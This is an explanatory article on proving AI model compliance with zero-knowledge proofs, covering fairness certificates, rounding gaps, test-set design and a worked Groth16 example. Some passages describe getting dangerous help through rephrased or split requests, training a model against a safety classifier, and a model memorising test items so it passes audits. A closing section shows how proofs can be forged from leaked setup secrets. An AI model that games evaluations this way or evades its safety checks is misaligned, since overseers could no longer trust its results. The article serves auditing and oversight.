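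FairProof handles networks built from ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into flat-sided cells and behaves like a weighted sum inside each one. FairProof starts in the applicant's cell and searches outwards for the nearest side where the decision changes. It repeats the search for each combination of sensitive features and reports the smallest distance as ε. To keep the circuit small, it measures the distance to the plane containing a side, which is never more than the distance to the side itself. The reported ε is therefore never too high if the arithmetic is exact.

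On a standard dataset of German loan applications, FairProof took 1.17 minutes on average to make a 43.5-kilobyte certificate for one applicant. But the networks had at most ten hidden neurons, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Zhong and colleagues tried FairProof on a network with a single hidden layer of 20 neurons, using their own version of a preprocessing step that Yadav and colleagues had not released. Four of the five proofs were unfinished after an hour, and the fifth ran out of memory on a machine with 512 gigabytes.

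### Azkaban and the rounding gap

FairProof's geometry assumes exact numbers, but its circuit has to use scaled and rounded ones. *Azkaban* (Das, Ng, Yang, Kolesnikov and Baluta, September 2026) pointed out that earlier protocols had overlooked how this rounding affects a certificate. A prover can do the rounded calculation correctly, and prove it, even though the conclusion about the model is false. Serving the rounded model does not fully solve this, because the certificate algorithm also rounds its own intermediate results.

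Rounding can make the circuit accept a model that it should reject. Suppose a policy says that income may add at most 0.83 to a score. The weight on income is one third, and the highest income in the region is 2.50, so the true maximum is 0.8333, which breaks the rule. With a scale of 100, the weight becomes 33 and the income 250. Their product is 8,250, and dividing by 100 and rounding down gives 82, which stands for 0.82 and passes the check.

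Azkaban uses interval analysis to prevent this. The prover carries two numbers instead of one rounded number, with the true value between them. After each step, it rounds the lower number down and the upper number up. Here the weight becomes the interval from 33 to 34, and the product runs from 8,250 to 8,500. After division, the interval runs from 0.82 to 0.85. Since the upper end is above 0.83, the circuit rejects the model. It would also reject the model if the limit were 0.84, even though the true value of 0.8333 would comply. Using more digits makes false rejections rarer.

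Intervals alone give poor results over many layers because they don't track how quantities depend on each other. If x lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts x − x between −1 and 1, though it is always 0. According to Zhong and colleagues, Azkaban therefore builds on DeepZono, an existing method for analysing networks whose weights are not secret. DeepZono writes each neuron's value as a formula in shared unknowns. For example, x could be written as 0.5 + 0.5e, where e lies between −1 and 1, so that e cancels in x − x. The unknowns cover all the inputs in the region, and Azkaban's intervals account for rounding.

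Doing this inside a zero-knowledge proof raises two further problems. The first is that interval arithmetic needs many comparisons, which take a lot of computation because numbers modulo a prime have no natural order. Azkaban has special procedures for division and for the long sums of products that make up most of a network's computation. The second is that the right formula for ReLU depends on whether a neuron's input is always positive, always negative or can be either. Revealing which case applies would leak information about the weights, so Azkaban hides it.

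Azkaban works on feed-forward networks, where each layer passes its results to the next, and on convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Baluta and colleagues report that it cut total proving time by up to two orders of magnitude compared with the best earlier protocol for individual fairness and handled much larger models. Azkaban can also certify robustness.

Zhong and colleagues report that Azkaban, with its extra care, makes proofs more slowly than a rival system, PANDA, and that its proofs are much larger. PANDA bounds each neuron's curve with one straight line above it and another below. The prover searches for good lines outside the proof and proves only that they are valid. For S-shaped curves, this takes checks at just four points: the two ends of the interval and the two places where the curve is as steep as the line. On networks with 2.9 million parameters,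 PANDA made its proofs in under six minutes, although the code for these tests left out the zero-knowledge part.

PANDA doesn't guarantee that its rounding is safe. Zhong and colleagues tested it only on inputs that the same method had already certified in ordinary arithmetic. PANDA certified all of them, but this test could not have revealed a case where rounding made it accept a false claim. Its bounds differed from the ordinary ones by up to 6% on image networks and by 12.6% on FairProof's small network, where it ran at lower precision. For a supervisor who expects a lender to exploit any gap, Azkaban's guarantee is worth the slower proofs.

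Each Azkaban certificate covers only the region around a single input, so a certificate for one applicant proves nothing about the next. Failure to get a certificate doesn't show that a model is unfair or fragile, because methods of this kind cannot certify every robust model. For example, PANDA's underlying method certified only 3 of 100 cases for a model that distinguishes human from machine-written text, and some of the other 97 may have been robust. Azkaban also handles only two kinds of network, which don't include the transformers behind large language models.

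### Policies with no agreed definition

A rule that a model must not help anyone build weapons is even harder, because nobody knows what P should compute. Whether an answer helps depends partly on facts outside the model, such as what the user already knows, what a search engine would have found and whether the user has a laboratory. The same explanation of a fermentation step could be vital to one person and useless to another. No calculation on the weights alone can determine whether an answer helps, so the provider has to prove something else instead.

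One substitute is for the provider to prove that its model refuses all 300 dangerous requests in a test set. As with the loan applications, this bounds the failure rate at about 1%, but only if real requests resemble the tests. People who want help with a weapon rephrase their requests, translate them or split them into harmless-looking parts until something works. Passing 300 tests cannot rule out that each new phrasing has just under a 1% chance of success, and at that rate someone who tried 300 independent phrasings would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

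Another substitute is a classifier, a second model that rates each answer as dangerous or harmless. P then runs both models and checks that the classifier rates every answer as harmless. This allows testing on many thousands of requests without human graders, but the proof depends on the classifier's accuracy. The classifier may miss a recipe written in code and flag a legitimate vaccine protocol.

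The provider can also train against the classifier. Suppose a model gives dangerous answers to 100 of 1,000 requests, and the classifier catches 90 of them. If the provider trains the model until those 90 are gone, it can prove a perfect score even though the model still gives dangerous answers to the other ten requests, or 1% of the total. This can happen without bad faith, since fixing the problems that a test finds is normal engineering.

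South and colleagues say that such proofs could include red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave, but they concede that a proved result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". A provider should therefore describe its proof in terms of what P computes. For example, a proof can support the claim "This classifier objected to none of the model's answers to these 1,000 requests", but not the much broader claim "The model does not help build weapons".

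### A proxy for the postcode

Even a policy with an exact definition can fail to achieve its purpose. If the lender replaces the postcode with the applicant's home broadband speed, which tends to be lower in rural areas, it can still prove that w₄ = 0. Individual fairness may not help either, because FairProof's definition treats every feature outside the sensitive list as ordinary. Two applicants with the same finances can therefore get different decisions if their broadband speeds differ by more than ε.

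The supervisor could add broadband speed to the sensitive list. But income and debts also vary by district. If the supervisor listed every feature linked to postcodes, the lender would have almost nothing left to base a decision on.

P could compare outcomes between groups instead of naming each proxy. For example, it could calculate the approval rates of rural and urban applicants in a test set and require them to be within five percentage points of each other. The test set would need to include postcodes, but the model would not receive them as input. *OATH* (Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) develops proofs for this type of fairness between demographic groups.

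A group comparison can also fail a lender that uses no proxy. If rural applicants earn less on average, a model based on income alone might approve 70% of urban applicants and 58% of rural ones. P could instead compare people with similar incomes and debts. If the rates were then 70% and 69%, finances would explain nearly all of the gap. If they were 70% and 60%, broadband speed would be the likely cause. The lender could prove the result of either comparison, but the supervisor has to decide which one expresses the policy.

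### Test sets that the provider controls

A provider who knows the test in advance can pass it without complying. In the extreme case, the lender's model stores the 300 test applications with the right answers and uses postcodes for everyone else. A zero-knowledge proof does not protect against this, because the committed model does get all 300 right and the proof is therefore valid. Scaramuzza and colleagues point to a precedent in the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, in which the carmaker's software behaved differently during emissions tests.

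If the lender commits to its weights before anyone chooses the test applications, it can't train the model on them. But the lender may worry that the supervisor will pick unusually hard cases. A standard cryptographic technique called coin tossing addresses this. Each side commits to a random number, then both reveal their numbers, and the sum determines which applications to draw. Neither side can control the sum as long as the other chose its number at random.

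*AudiFair* (Masserova, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) combines commitments, coin tossing and zero-knowledge proofs in a fairness audit. For a dataset of 10,000 people and a model of 100 small decision trees, the proof took 42 seconds to make and two to check.

A random draw doesn't help if the lender supplied the pool of applications and left out the rural ones. It also doesn't prevent repeated attempts. A model with a failure rate of 1% has a 4.9% chance of passing 300 random tests. If the lender commits to 20 such models and each is tested on a fresh draw, the chance that at least one passes is about 63%. The lender can then show the supervisor only the proof for a model that passed. Zhong and colleagues warn that providers could present robustness certificates selectively in the same way. The supervisor therefore needs a record of every commitment and every draw, including the failures.

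### Secret policies

So far, the verifier has been able to read P. A provider might prefer to keep it secret, perhaps because it contains a confidential fraud rule or a private test set. But if nobody outside the company knows P, the provider can choose a circuit that outputs 1 for any weights, and the proof would be valid but worthless. Publishing a commitment to P would stop the provider from changing it later, but not from choosing a useless rule in the first place.

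An outside party could read P and sign its hash. The public would then rely on that party to vouch for what the policy says and on the proof to show that the model satisfies it. South and colleagues suggest two other ways a hidden test set could be useful. A company could compare successive models on the same test set, identified by its hash. It could also prove facts about the data, such as how many of the applications come from rural districts.

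Sometimes the supervisor wants to hide the test from the provider instead, so that the provider can't train on it. An ordinary compliance proof can't keep the test hidden, because the provider has to run the weights through P to make the proof. But the supervisor can delay disclosure. It first commits to the test questions, then the provider commits to the weights, and only then does the supervisor reveal the questions. This protects the test for one version of the model. The next version needs new questions, because the provider's engineers have seen the old ones.

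## How a Groth16 proof is made and checked

Once the lender and the supervisor agree on what P should compute, the lender prepares P for Groth16 by rewriting it as a list of multiplications and then rewriting that list as one equation between polynomials. A one-time setup produces public keys for that equation. The lender uses the keys to make the proof, and the supervisor uses them to check it.

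A model with two weights is small enough to follow through every step. It calculates

y = w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂

where x₁ = 4 is an applicant's income and x₂ = 5 is their savings, both in convenient units. The lender's secret weights are w₁ = 3 and w₂ = 2, so the score y is 12 + 10 = 22. The supervisor knows the two inputs and the score. The lender wants to prove that it knows weights that give this score, without revealing them.

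### From a program to constraints

Developers rarely write circuits by hand. They usually write in a special language such as Circom or Noir, whose compiler produces what Groth16 needs, according to Alin Tomescu's *Groth16*, a detailed walk-through of the system. The compiler's output is a list of rank-1 constraints. Each constraint requires that one weighted sum of the circuit's values, multiplied by a second weighted sum, equals a third. The example needs two constraints:

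| Constraint | Left | Right | Output | With the lender's numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₁ | x₁ | m | 3 × 4 = 12 |
| 2 | w₂ | x₂ | y − m | 2 × 5 = 22 − 12 |

The lender also keeps the intermediate result m secret. The program adds two products, but the addition needs no constraint of its own because y − m is already a weighted sum. For the same reason, additions need no constraints of their own in *On the Size of Pairing-based Non-interactive Arguments* (Groth, 2016), the paper that introduced the system. This helps with neural networks, which consist largely of long sums of products.

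The circuit's values form the list 1, 4, 5, 22, 3, 2, 12. The leading 1 lets the sums include constants. The first four numbers are public and make up the statement, and the last three are the witness.

Other operations must be handled indirectly. A circuit cannot divide, for example, so the lender supplies the quotient as an extra secret value and a constraint checks it by multiplication. To prove that 22 divided by 2 is 11, the lender supplies 11 and the circuit checks that 11 × 2 = 22.

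### One equation for all the constraints

Checking two constraints one at a time is easy, but a realistic circuit can have millions. Groth16 combines them with a method that goes back to Gennaro, Gentry and colleagues, in *Quadratic Span Programs and Succinct NIZKs without PCPs* (2013). It gives each constraint a number, here 1 and 2, and looks for polynomials that take the right values at those numbers:

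- U = 4 − X gives the left sides, 3 at X = 1 and 2 at X = 2.
- V = X + 3 gives the right sides, 4 and 5.
- W = 14 − 2X gives the outputs, 12 and 10. (W here is a polynomial, not the model's weights.)

Both constraints hold exactly when UV − W is zero at X = 1 and at X = 2. A polynomial that is zero at both points is a multiple of (X − 1)(X − 2). The lender's polynomials pass this test:

UV − W = (4 − X)(X + 3) − (14 − 2X) = −X² + 3X − 2 = −(X − 1)(X − 2)

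The quotient, usually written h, is −1. If the lender had used w₂ = 3 instead, U would be 3 everywhere and UV − W would be 5(X − 1). That is zero at X = 1 but not at X = 2, so it is not divisible by (X − 1)(X − 2). With more constraints the polynomials become longer, but there is still only one equation, UV − W = h × t, where t is the product of (X − 1), (X − 2) and so on up to the last constraint.

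The supervisor can check the two sides at one random point instead of comparing them term by term. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points, and on BN254 there are more than 10⁷⁶ points to choose from. For a circuit with a million constraints, a false equation would hold at fewer than two million of them, so the check would almost certainly expose it.

This works only if the lender does not know the point in advance. Suppose it has used w₂ = 3 and learns that the test will be at X = 3. At that point, 5(X − 1) is 10 and (X − 1)(X − 2) is 2, so a false quotient of 5 would pass.

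The setup has to prepare keys for this equation before anyone knows the weights, so it can't use U itself, but it can use the fixed polynomial that multiplies each weight in U. The weight w₁ appears only on the left of constraint 1, so its contribution is w₁ × (2 − X), which is w₁ at X = 1 and zero at X = 2. The contribution of w₂ is w₂ × (X − 1). With the lender's weights, these add up to 3(2 − X) + 2(X − 1) = 4 − X. A quadratic arithmetic program is the full set of these polynomials, three for each value in the circuit, together with t. It describes the circuit, and the lender only has to supply the multipliers.

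### Other weights with the same score

Weights other than the lender's can also give 22. For example, −2 and 6 give −8 + 30 = 22. Then m = −8, U = 8X − 10 and W = 38X − 46, so UV − W = 8(X − 1)(X − 2), which divides evenly by (X − 1)(X − 2) with a quotient of 8. Any w₁ works with a suitable w₂, because the circuit's arithmetic modulo p always allows division by 5.

A proof for these two constraints therefore says almost nothing about the lender's model. Anyone could make one by picking a w₁ and solving for w₂. The lender has to add constraints that tie the weights to its commitment:

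Hash(w₁, w₂, r) = c

Here c becomes a fourth public input, and the random number r becomes another secret value. The weights −2 and 6 no longer help because the commitment is binding.

A circuit for SHA-256 needs tens of thousands of constraints because the hash works on individual bits. Designers therefore often use hash functions built from additions and multiplications, such as Poseidon, which needs a few hundred.

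The postcode policy takes just one more. In the lender's full model the postcode weight is w₄, and the constraint is

w₄ × 1 = 0

A compliance proof needs only this constraint and those for the commitment. If the lender also keeps the constraints for the score, extended to all four weights, a single proof shows that the committed model does not use postcodes and that it gave this applicant this score.

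A policy that tolerates a very small postcode weight needs more constraints, because it calls for a comparison. Suppose weights are in thousandths and w₄ may lie anywhere from −4 to 3. The lender then supplies three secret values b₀, b₁ and b₂, and the circuit checks that

(w₄ + 4) × 1 = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂

and that b × (b − 1) = 0 for each of the three. The last condition holds only if b is 0 or 1, so the right-hand side can only be a whole number from 0 to 7. This range check takes four constraints. A neural network has to make a similar but longer check every time it rounds a number or replaces a negative one with zero.

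### Multiplying hidden numbers

To test the equation at a point it doesn't know, the lender has to calculate with a hidden number. Schnorr's protocol hid the secret 7 by publishing 2⁷ modulo 23. Groth16 hides numbers as points on an elliptic curve, which has a rule for adding two points to get a third. Adding together *a* copies of a fixed starting point gives a point written [*a*]. On a strong curve, nobody can work back from [*a*] to *a*.

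Someone who has [a] and [b] but knows neither number can still add the points to get [a + b]. They can also multiply a hidden number by a known one, since [a] + [a] + [a] is [3a]. But they cannot calculate [ab].

A verifier can check a product with a pairing, which takes two points, [a] and [b], and returns a value that depends only on the product ab. The pairing of [3] and [4] gives the same value as the pairing of [2] and [6], so the verifier can see that the products are equal without learning any of the four numbers. The output is not a point on the original curve, so it cannot go into a second pairing. One multiplication is enough here because the equation UV − W = h × t never multiplies more than two unknown quantities.

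The most efficient pairings take their two points from different groups. On BN254, a point in the first group takes 32 bytes and a point in the second takes 64. The lender therefore puts two of its three proof points in the first group.

### The setup

Whoever runs the setup picks five random secrets. Real ones have up to 77 digits on BN254, but small ones are enough to show what happens:

| Secret | Value here | Purpose |
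|---|---|---|
| τ (tau) | 3 | The hidden point at which the supervisor tests the equation |
| α and β | 2 and 8 | Make the lender use the same values throughout the proof |
| γ | 7 | Protects the public inputs from interference by the lender |
| δ | 5 | Marks the part of the equation that the lender supplies |

The setup then publishes, in hidden form, the building blocks for the proof and the check. They include powers of τ, from which the lender can calculate U and V at the hidden point, and the points [α], [β], [γ] and [δ]. They also include one bundle for each value on the circuit's list. The bundle adds up

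β × (the value's polynomial in U) + α × (its polynomial in V) + (its polynomial in W)

at the point τ, and divides the result by γ if the value is public or by δ if it is secret. For w₁, which appears only in U, the bundle is β(2 − τ)/δ. For y, which appears only in W, it is (τ − 1)/γ. The last building block is t(τ)/δ, which the lender needs for the quotient. Larger circuits also need this number multiplied by powers of τ.

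The setup publishes 18 points for the example with two constraints. For a circuit with a million constraints and a million values, Groth's formulas give about three million points in the first group and one million in the second, which take up about 160 megabytes on BN254. The supervisor needs only a small part of these keys, and the size of that part grows with the number of public inputs.

Whoever ran the setup must then destroy the five secrets, because anyone who kept them could forge proofs. *Bionetta* (2025), which applies Groth16 to machine learning on users' devices, calls them "toxic waste".

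### Making the proof

The lender starts by calculating every value in the circuit, including m, and the quotient h. It picks two fresh random numbers, r and s, which have nothing to do with the random number in the commitment. Here r = 2 and s = 1. At τ = 3, the polynomials have the values U = 1, V = 6 and t = 2. The proof consists of three hidden numbers:

1. A = α + U(τ) + rδ = 2 + 1 + 10 = 13.
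2. B = β + V(τ) + sδ = 8 + 6 + 5 = 19.
3. C = (S + h(τ)t(τ))/δ + sA + rB − rsδ = (−28 − 2)/5 + 13 + 38 − 10 = 35.

S is the secret values' share of the bundles before the division by δ. In the example, S is the sum of 3 × β(2 − τ) for w₁, 2 × β(τ − 1) for w₂, and 12 × (3 − 2τ) for m, which is −24 + 32 − 36 = −28.

The lender never sees the numbers 13, 19 and 35, because it doesn't know τ or the other setup secrets. It calculates the points [13], [19] and [35] by combining published points. For A, it knows that U is 4 − X, so it adds [α], four times [1] and twice [δ], and subtracts [τ].

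### Checking the proof

The supervisor first combines the bundles for the public inputs into a hidden number I:

I = (4 × α(2 − τ) + 5 × α(τ − 1) + 22 × (τ − 1))/γ = (−8 + 20 + 44)/7 = 8

It then uses pairings to check the verification equation:

A × B = α × β + I × γ + C × δ

In the example, the left side is 13 × 19 = 247. The right side is 2 × 8 + 8 × 7 + 35 × 5 = 16 + 56 + 175, which is also 247, so the supervisor accepts the proof. If the lender presented the same proof with a score of 23, the right side would be 249 and the check would fail.

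To see why an honest proof always passes, ignore r and s for a moment. A × B is then

(α + U)(β + V) = αβ + βU + αV + UV

The polynomial equation says that UV equals W + h × t, so without the random numbers, A × B is αβ + (βU + αV + W) + h × t. The part in parentheses is the sum of all the bundles. The supervisor calculates the public share of this sum as I × γ, and the lender puts the rest into C together with h × t. The random numbers add further terms to A × B, all multiples of δ, and the terms sA + rB − rsδ in C match them exactly.

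### What each secret is for

The setup needs α and β because without them the lender could pass the check with made-up numbers. Suppose the lender sent only hidden versions of U(τ), V(τ), W(τ) and h(τ)t(τ), and the supervisor checked that the product of the first two equaled the sum of the last two. The lender could send hidden versions of 2, 3, 5 and 1, which would pass because 2 × 3 = 5 + 1, without using any model weights.

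Because A contains α and B contains β, the product A × B contains βU and αV. The lender has to match those terms in C, and it can do so only with the bundles. Each value has a single bundle that covers every place the value appears in the circuit, so a lender that uses 3 for a weight in one constraint can't use −2 for it in another. Groth proved that a lender who passes the check must know a full set of values that satisfies the constraints. His proof assumes that a cheating lender can only combine the published points using the ordinary operations of the curve and the pairing. He calls this an "aggressive stance", which he took to make the system as efficient as possible.

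The secrets γ and δ keep the public and secret bundles separate. If the setup divided all bundles by the same number, the lender could tell the supervisor that the score was 30 while using 22 in its own calculation. The supervisor's I would contain eight extra copies of the bundle for y, and the lender could subtract them in C. With separate divisors, the bundle for y is available only divided by γ, and that γ doesn't cancel in a term multiplied by δ. zkSecurity's *Groth16, Intuitively*, which derives the equation step by step, calls such numbers "separator factors".

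The random numbers r and s keep the weights secret. Without them, A would be α + U(τ), which depends only on the weights and the fixed keys, so a rival could find the weights by guessing, as with a bare hash. With r = 3 and s = 4, the lender's proof would be 18, 34 and 108 instead of 13, 19 and 35, and both versions pass.

The proof contains no information about which weights the lender used. The weights −2 and 6 would also have produced 13, 19 and 35 if the lender had picked r = −3/5 and s = 1. (Modulo p, −3/5 is the whole number that gives −3 when multiplied by 5.) Even someone who knew all five setup secrets couldn't tell the two cases apart. Cryptographers call this perfect zero-knowledge, and it holds however much computing power an attacker has. Soundness holds only against attackers with limited computing power, so a weak curve exposes the supervisor to forged proofs but doesn't let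 a rival read the weights from a proof.

### What a proof costs

A Groth16 proof is always three points, regardless of the circuit's size. On BN254, the points take up 32, 64 and 32 bytes when compressed, or 128 bytes in total. *BN254 Point Compression for L2s* gives a total of 256 bytes for uncompressed points. On BLS12-381, which uses larger numbers, the compressed total is 192 bytes. BN254 is the usual choice, although Basis Desk's *Ethereum Foundation* (2026) reports that the Ethereum Foundation recently issued a security warning about it.

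Checking takes three pairings, since the product α × β is the same every time and the supervisor can store it. Tomescu puts the time at 1.2 milliseconds. The supervisor also does one point multiplication for each public input. This is trivial for a score and two inputs, but a test set of 300 applications with 20 numbers each would add 6,000 multiplications. The designer can avoid this by making only a hash of the test set a public input. The supervisor then hashes the test set, and the circuit checks that the data the lender used has the same hash. This check adds to the lender's work.

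Groth's system improved on Pinocchio, an earlier system of the same type that needed eight points and eleven pairings. Groth also showed that no proof of this type can consist of a single point. Newer systems save some bytes in other ways. *zkSNARKs with short proof sizes* describes how Polymath replaces the large point of the second group with a smaller point and an ordinary number. This reduces the proof from 192 to 176 bytes on BLS12-381 but saves nothing on BN254. Such savings matter on a blockchain, where users pay for every byte, but they matter little to a supervisor who receives a few proofs a year.

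The lender does most of the computation. It has to calculate every value in the circuit, find the quotient polynomial and multiply published points by its secret values. For a circuit with a million constraints and a million values, Groth's formulas give about four million point multiplications in the first group and one million in the second. Finding the quotient takes time proportional to n log n for n constraints, so doubling the circuit slightly more than doubles that time. Making a proof for a large neural network can therefore take a long time, even though the supervisor's check takes milliseconds.

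### When the policy or the model changes

Every new circuit needs a new setup. The bundles contain the circuit's own polynomials multiplied by α and β and divided by γ or δ, so nobody can adapt them to another circuit without the secrets. Some changes on the lender's side leave the circuit as it was:

- Retraining changes the weights and the commitment, but the same keys still work if the new model has the same design.
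- New applicants change only the public inputs.
- A new limit, such as a gap in approval rates of three percentage points instead of five, needs no new setup if the designer made the limit a public input. It does if the limit is a constant in the circuit.

Adding a layer to a neural network, storing its weights with more digits, or adding a new kind of rule usually changes the circuit. Correcting a mistake in the circuit also changes it, as zkSecurity points out, so fixing an error in the postcode constraint would mean repeating the whole setup.

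Designers can allow for some changes in advance. The circuit could have a public flag f for each weight w and check that f × w = 0, which forces the weight to be zero if its flag is 1 and leaves it free if its flag is 0. The supervisor could then extend the ban from postcodes to broadband speed by changing one flag from 0 to 1. These checks add one constraint per weight. Dummy layers, which can hide a network's dimensions, would also let one circuit serve several networks up to a maximum size, though the lender would have to prove the unused layers every time. Neither method helps when the supervisor switches from a rule about weights to a rule about approval rates.

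Repeating the setup takes organisation as well as computing time. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, warns that a malicious setup allows undetectable fake proofs, so each new setup needs as much care as the first. Usually several participants generate the secrets jointly, so that the setup is secure if at least one of them is honest. The cryptocurrency Zcash had about 200 participants when it set up its Groth16 system in 2018. A supervisor of 200 lenders, each with its own model design, might have to organise 200 setups and repeat some of them after every rule change. It would also have to record which verification key belongs to which version of which policy, because a proof that passes with an outdated key only shows compliance with an earlier version.

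If only the supervisor relies on the proof, it could run the setup itself, since it could deceive only itself with a forged proof. The lender would still have to check that the published keys are well formed before using them. But customers who also wanted to rely on the proof would have to trust the supervisor not to forge one.

### PLONK and hash-based systems

Other proof systems avoid the repeated setup, but their proofs are longer. *PLONK* (Gabizon, Williamson and Ciobotaru, 2019) describes a universal setup, which serves every circuit up to a maximum size. The published points encode only powers of a single secret and nothing about any particular circuit, so anyone can derive the keys for a new circuit from them without knowing the secret. The setup is also updatable. A new participant can add randomness at any time, and soundness requires only one contributor to have been honest. A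 supervisor that distrusts the existing setup can therefore add its own contribution before using it.

A PLONK proof is about half a kilobyte (Sefranek, 2023, *How to Simulate PLONK*). Checking it takes two pairings and 16 or 18 point multiplications, depending on the version, which is about as much work as checking a Groth16 proof. Making it takes more work because additions add to the work, unlike in Groth16. Gabizon and colleagues estimate 1.1 times the work of Groth16 for a circuit without additions, 2.25 times with two additions per multiplication and three times with five. These ratios count only point multiplications. A neuron that adds up 1,000 products needs 1,000 constraints in Groth16 but 1,999 gates in the original version of PLONK. In 2019, PLONK could prove circuits with more than a million gates in under 23 seconds on a tablet computer.

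Hash-based systems, such as STARKs, need no secrets in the setup. They use Merkle trees instead of hidden points on a curve. The prover commits to a long table of polynomial values, and the verifier checks a random selection of them. PLONK can also work this way by replacing its pairing-based commitments with hash-based ones, as *Chapter 13* of an online book on proof systems explains.

| | Groth16 | PLONK with pairings | Hash-based systems |
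|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | Secret, once for each circuit | Secret, once for all circuits up to a maximum size | No secrets |
| Proof size | 128 bytes on BN254 | About half a kilobyte | Often hundreds of kilobytes |
| Check | Three pairings, plus work for each public input | Two pairings and some point multiplications | Many hashes, growing slowly with the circuit |
| Large quantum computer | Could forge proofs | Could forge proofs | No known attack |

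Hash-based proofs rely on their own assumptions. In December 2025, Coinlive reported that researchers had disproved some of the mathematical conjectures behind STARK-based systems for Ethereum, reducing the systems' effective security. The Ethereum Foundation responded with targets for a higher level of security and, by the end of 2026, proofs of less than 300 kilobytes. A 300-kilobyte proof would be more than 2,000 times the size of a Groth16 proof, but a supervisor could still receive it by email.

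The last row of the table matters for records that must remain convincing for decades. The Ethereum Foundation advises moving to hash-based or lattice-based systems when soundness must hold against a future quantum computer. A supervisor who receives a Groth16 proof today and keeps a trustworthy record of the date could still rely on it later, provided nobody could have forged it at the time. Someone who first sees the proof after such computers exist could not rely on it without a record of its age.

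For a lender that proves thousands of decisions with one stable model, the setup is a small part of the total work, and Groth16's efficient proving and short proofs may justify it. Consensys' *Prove schemes and curves*, the documentation for a software library that offers both systems, recommends Groth16 for many proofs of the same circuit and PLONK for many different circuits. A supervisor with many lenders and changing rules needs many different circuits, so it would do better with PLONK or a hash-based system unless proof size is critical.

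Some projects combine two proof systems. The prover first makes a long hash-based proof, then uses Groth16 to prove that the long proof passes its check. The Groth16 circuit contains only the checking procedure, so one setup can serve many policies and models, and the final proof is still three points. *Proof Size of Pairing-based SNARKs* describes this compression as Groth16's typical use today. However, a flaw in either system is enough to let a false statement through.

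## What can make a Groth16 proof untrustworthy

A Groth16 proof of a false statement can pass the check. This can happen if someone knows the secret numbers from the setup, if the elliptic curve no longer hides those numbers, or if the code contains a mistake. A forged proof looks like any other, so the supervisor can't find the problem by examining the proof and has to judge the setup, the curve and the code.

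### Forging a proof with the setup secrets

The supervisor accepts a proof if A × B = α × β + I × γ + C × δ, where I combines the public inputs. An honest lender calculates A, B and C from its weights, but a forger can do without any. It copies the points [α] and [β] from the published keys and uses them as A and B. The left side is then α × β, and the check succeeds if the other two terms cancel out:

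C = −I × γ/δ

Anyone can calculate the point [I] from the public keys. To turn it into C, the forger needs only the number γ/δ.

In the example with two weights, γ was 7 and δ was 5. Suppose a forger wants to claim a score of 24 instead of 22. Then I × γ is −8 + 20 + 48 = 60, and C is −60/5 = −12. The left side of the check is 2 × 8 = 16 and the right side is 16 + 60 − 60 = 16, so the supervisor accepts a proof made without any weights. The same method works for a circuit that contains the commitment and the postcode rule, so a lender with w₄ = 5 could get the supervisor to accept a proof that w₄ = 0. This forgery would stand out because A is identical to [α], but a forger can disguise it by mixing in random numbers, much as an honest lender does with r and s.

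### Why one honest participant is enough

To keep anyone from learning γ/δ, several parties can generate the secrets together in what cryptographers call a ceremony. Suppose a banking association, a consumer group and a university produce δ, starting from 1:

1. The banking association picks the secret number 4 and publishes [4].
2. The consumer group picks 3, adds up three copies of [4] and publishes [12].
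3. The university picks 6, adds up six copies of [12] and publishes [72].

Each participant also adjusts the other published points that depend on δ, attaches a short proof that it made the same change everywhere, and then deletes its number. If the university really deletes its number, the other two know only that δ is 12 times an unknown number, and in arithmetic modulo a large prime that product could be anything. The supervisor doesn't need to know which participant was honest, as long as at least one was.

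Groth16 ceremonies usually have two stages. The first produces hidden powers of τ, together with α and β, and its results work for any circuit up to a maximum size. The second produces δ and is specific to one circuit. A supervisor that changes its policy can therefore reuse the results of the first stage, but it still has to gather participants for the second.

A long list of participants in the setup ceremony is reassuring only if they are independent. One company could appear under 50 names, or all 50 participants could use a program that generates predictable random numbers. Someone also has to check the ceremony's public record and confirm that the keys in use come from its last step.

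A lender must not run the setup alone for its own compliance circuit, because it would know γ and δ, and the supervisor would have to trust it to delete them. The supervisor asked for a proof to avoid that kind of trust, so the proof would be worth no more than a signed claim. The simplest remedy is for the supervisor to take part in the ceremony. A consumer group that wants to rely on the proofs can also take part, so that it doesn't have to trust the supervisor. The lender can contribute too, since its number does no harm if anyone else deletes theirs.

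### Setups that went wrong

Common software starts the second stage with γ and δ both equal to 1, and the first participant's contribution changes δ. If the developers skip this stage, everyone knows that γ/δ is 1, and a forger only has to set C = −I. In early 2026 the privacy applications Veil Cash and FOOM Cash both lost money because their developers had left the two values equal. A supervisor can rule out this mistake by checking that the points [γ] and [δ] in the verification key differ.

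A faulty design can make a setup insecure even if every participant is honest. In 2016, six people ran the first setup for the cryptocurrency Zcash, which then used an older proof system than Groth16. Following that system's design, the setup published some values that the prover didn't need. In March 2018, Ariel Gabizon noticed that anyone could use them to forge proofs and create coins from nothing. The Zcash company fixed the problem that October by moving to Groth16, but didn't disclose it until February 2019. It found no sign that anyone had forged coins, but perfect zero-knowledge makes forgeries hard to detect.

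### The warning about BN254

Even if every participant deletes its number, the point [δ] remains public, and in principle an attacker can calculate δ from it. The curve has to make that calculation too long to finish. Cryptographers measure the difficulty in bits, and a curve with 128 bits of security would take about 2¹²⁸ steps to break.

BN254 is easier to attack than ordinary curves of the same size because its pairing lets an attacker convert a problem about points into one about numbers in a larger system, where mathematicians have better methods. Estimates of BN254's security were once about 128 bits, but fell to roughly 100 after Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a faster method in 2016.

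On 6 December 2026 the Ethereum Foundation warned developers to treat BN254 as insecure. Halvorsen (2026), in *Buterin*, reports that the foundation advised users of Tornado Cash, which relies on Groth16, to withdraw their funds over the coming weeks. According to Abrams, the foundation considers the Ethereum blockchain and ordinary wallets safe. Those wallets sign with a different curve, which has no efficient pairing.

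Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, estimated that BN254 has about 78 bits of security, or perhaps 60 if rumoured advances are real. A cluster running a trillion steps a second would take about 9,600 years to perform 2⁷⁸ steps, but 13 days to perform 2⁶⁰. Buterin pointed out that nobody had shown a new attack, so *AI Elliptic Curve Weakness* (Stone, 2026) goes too far in listing BN254 as "confirmed broken".

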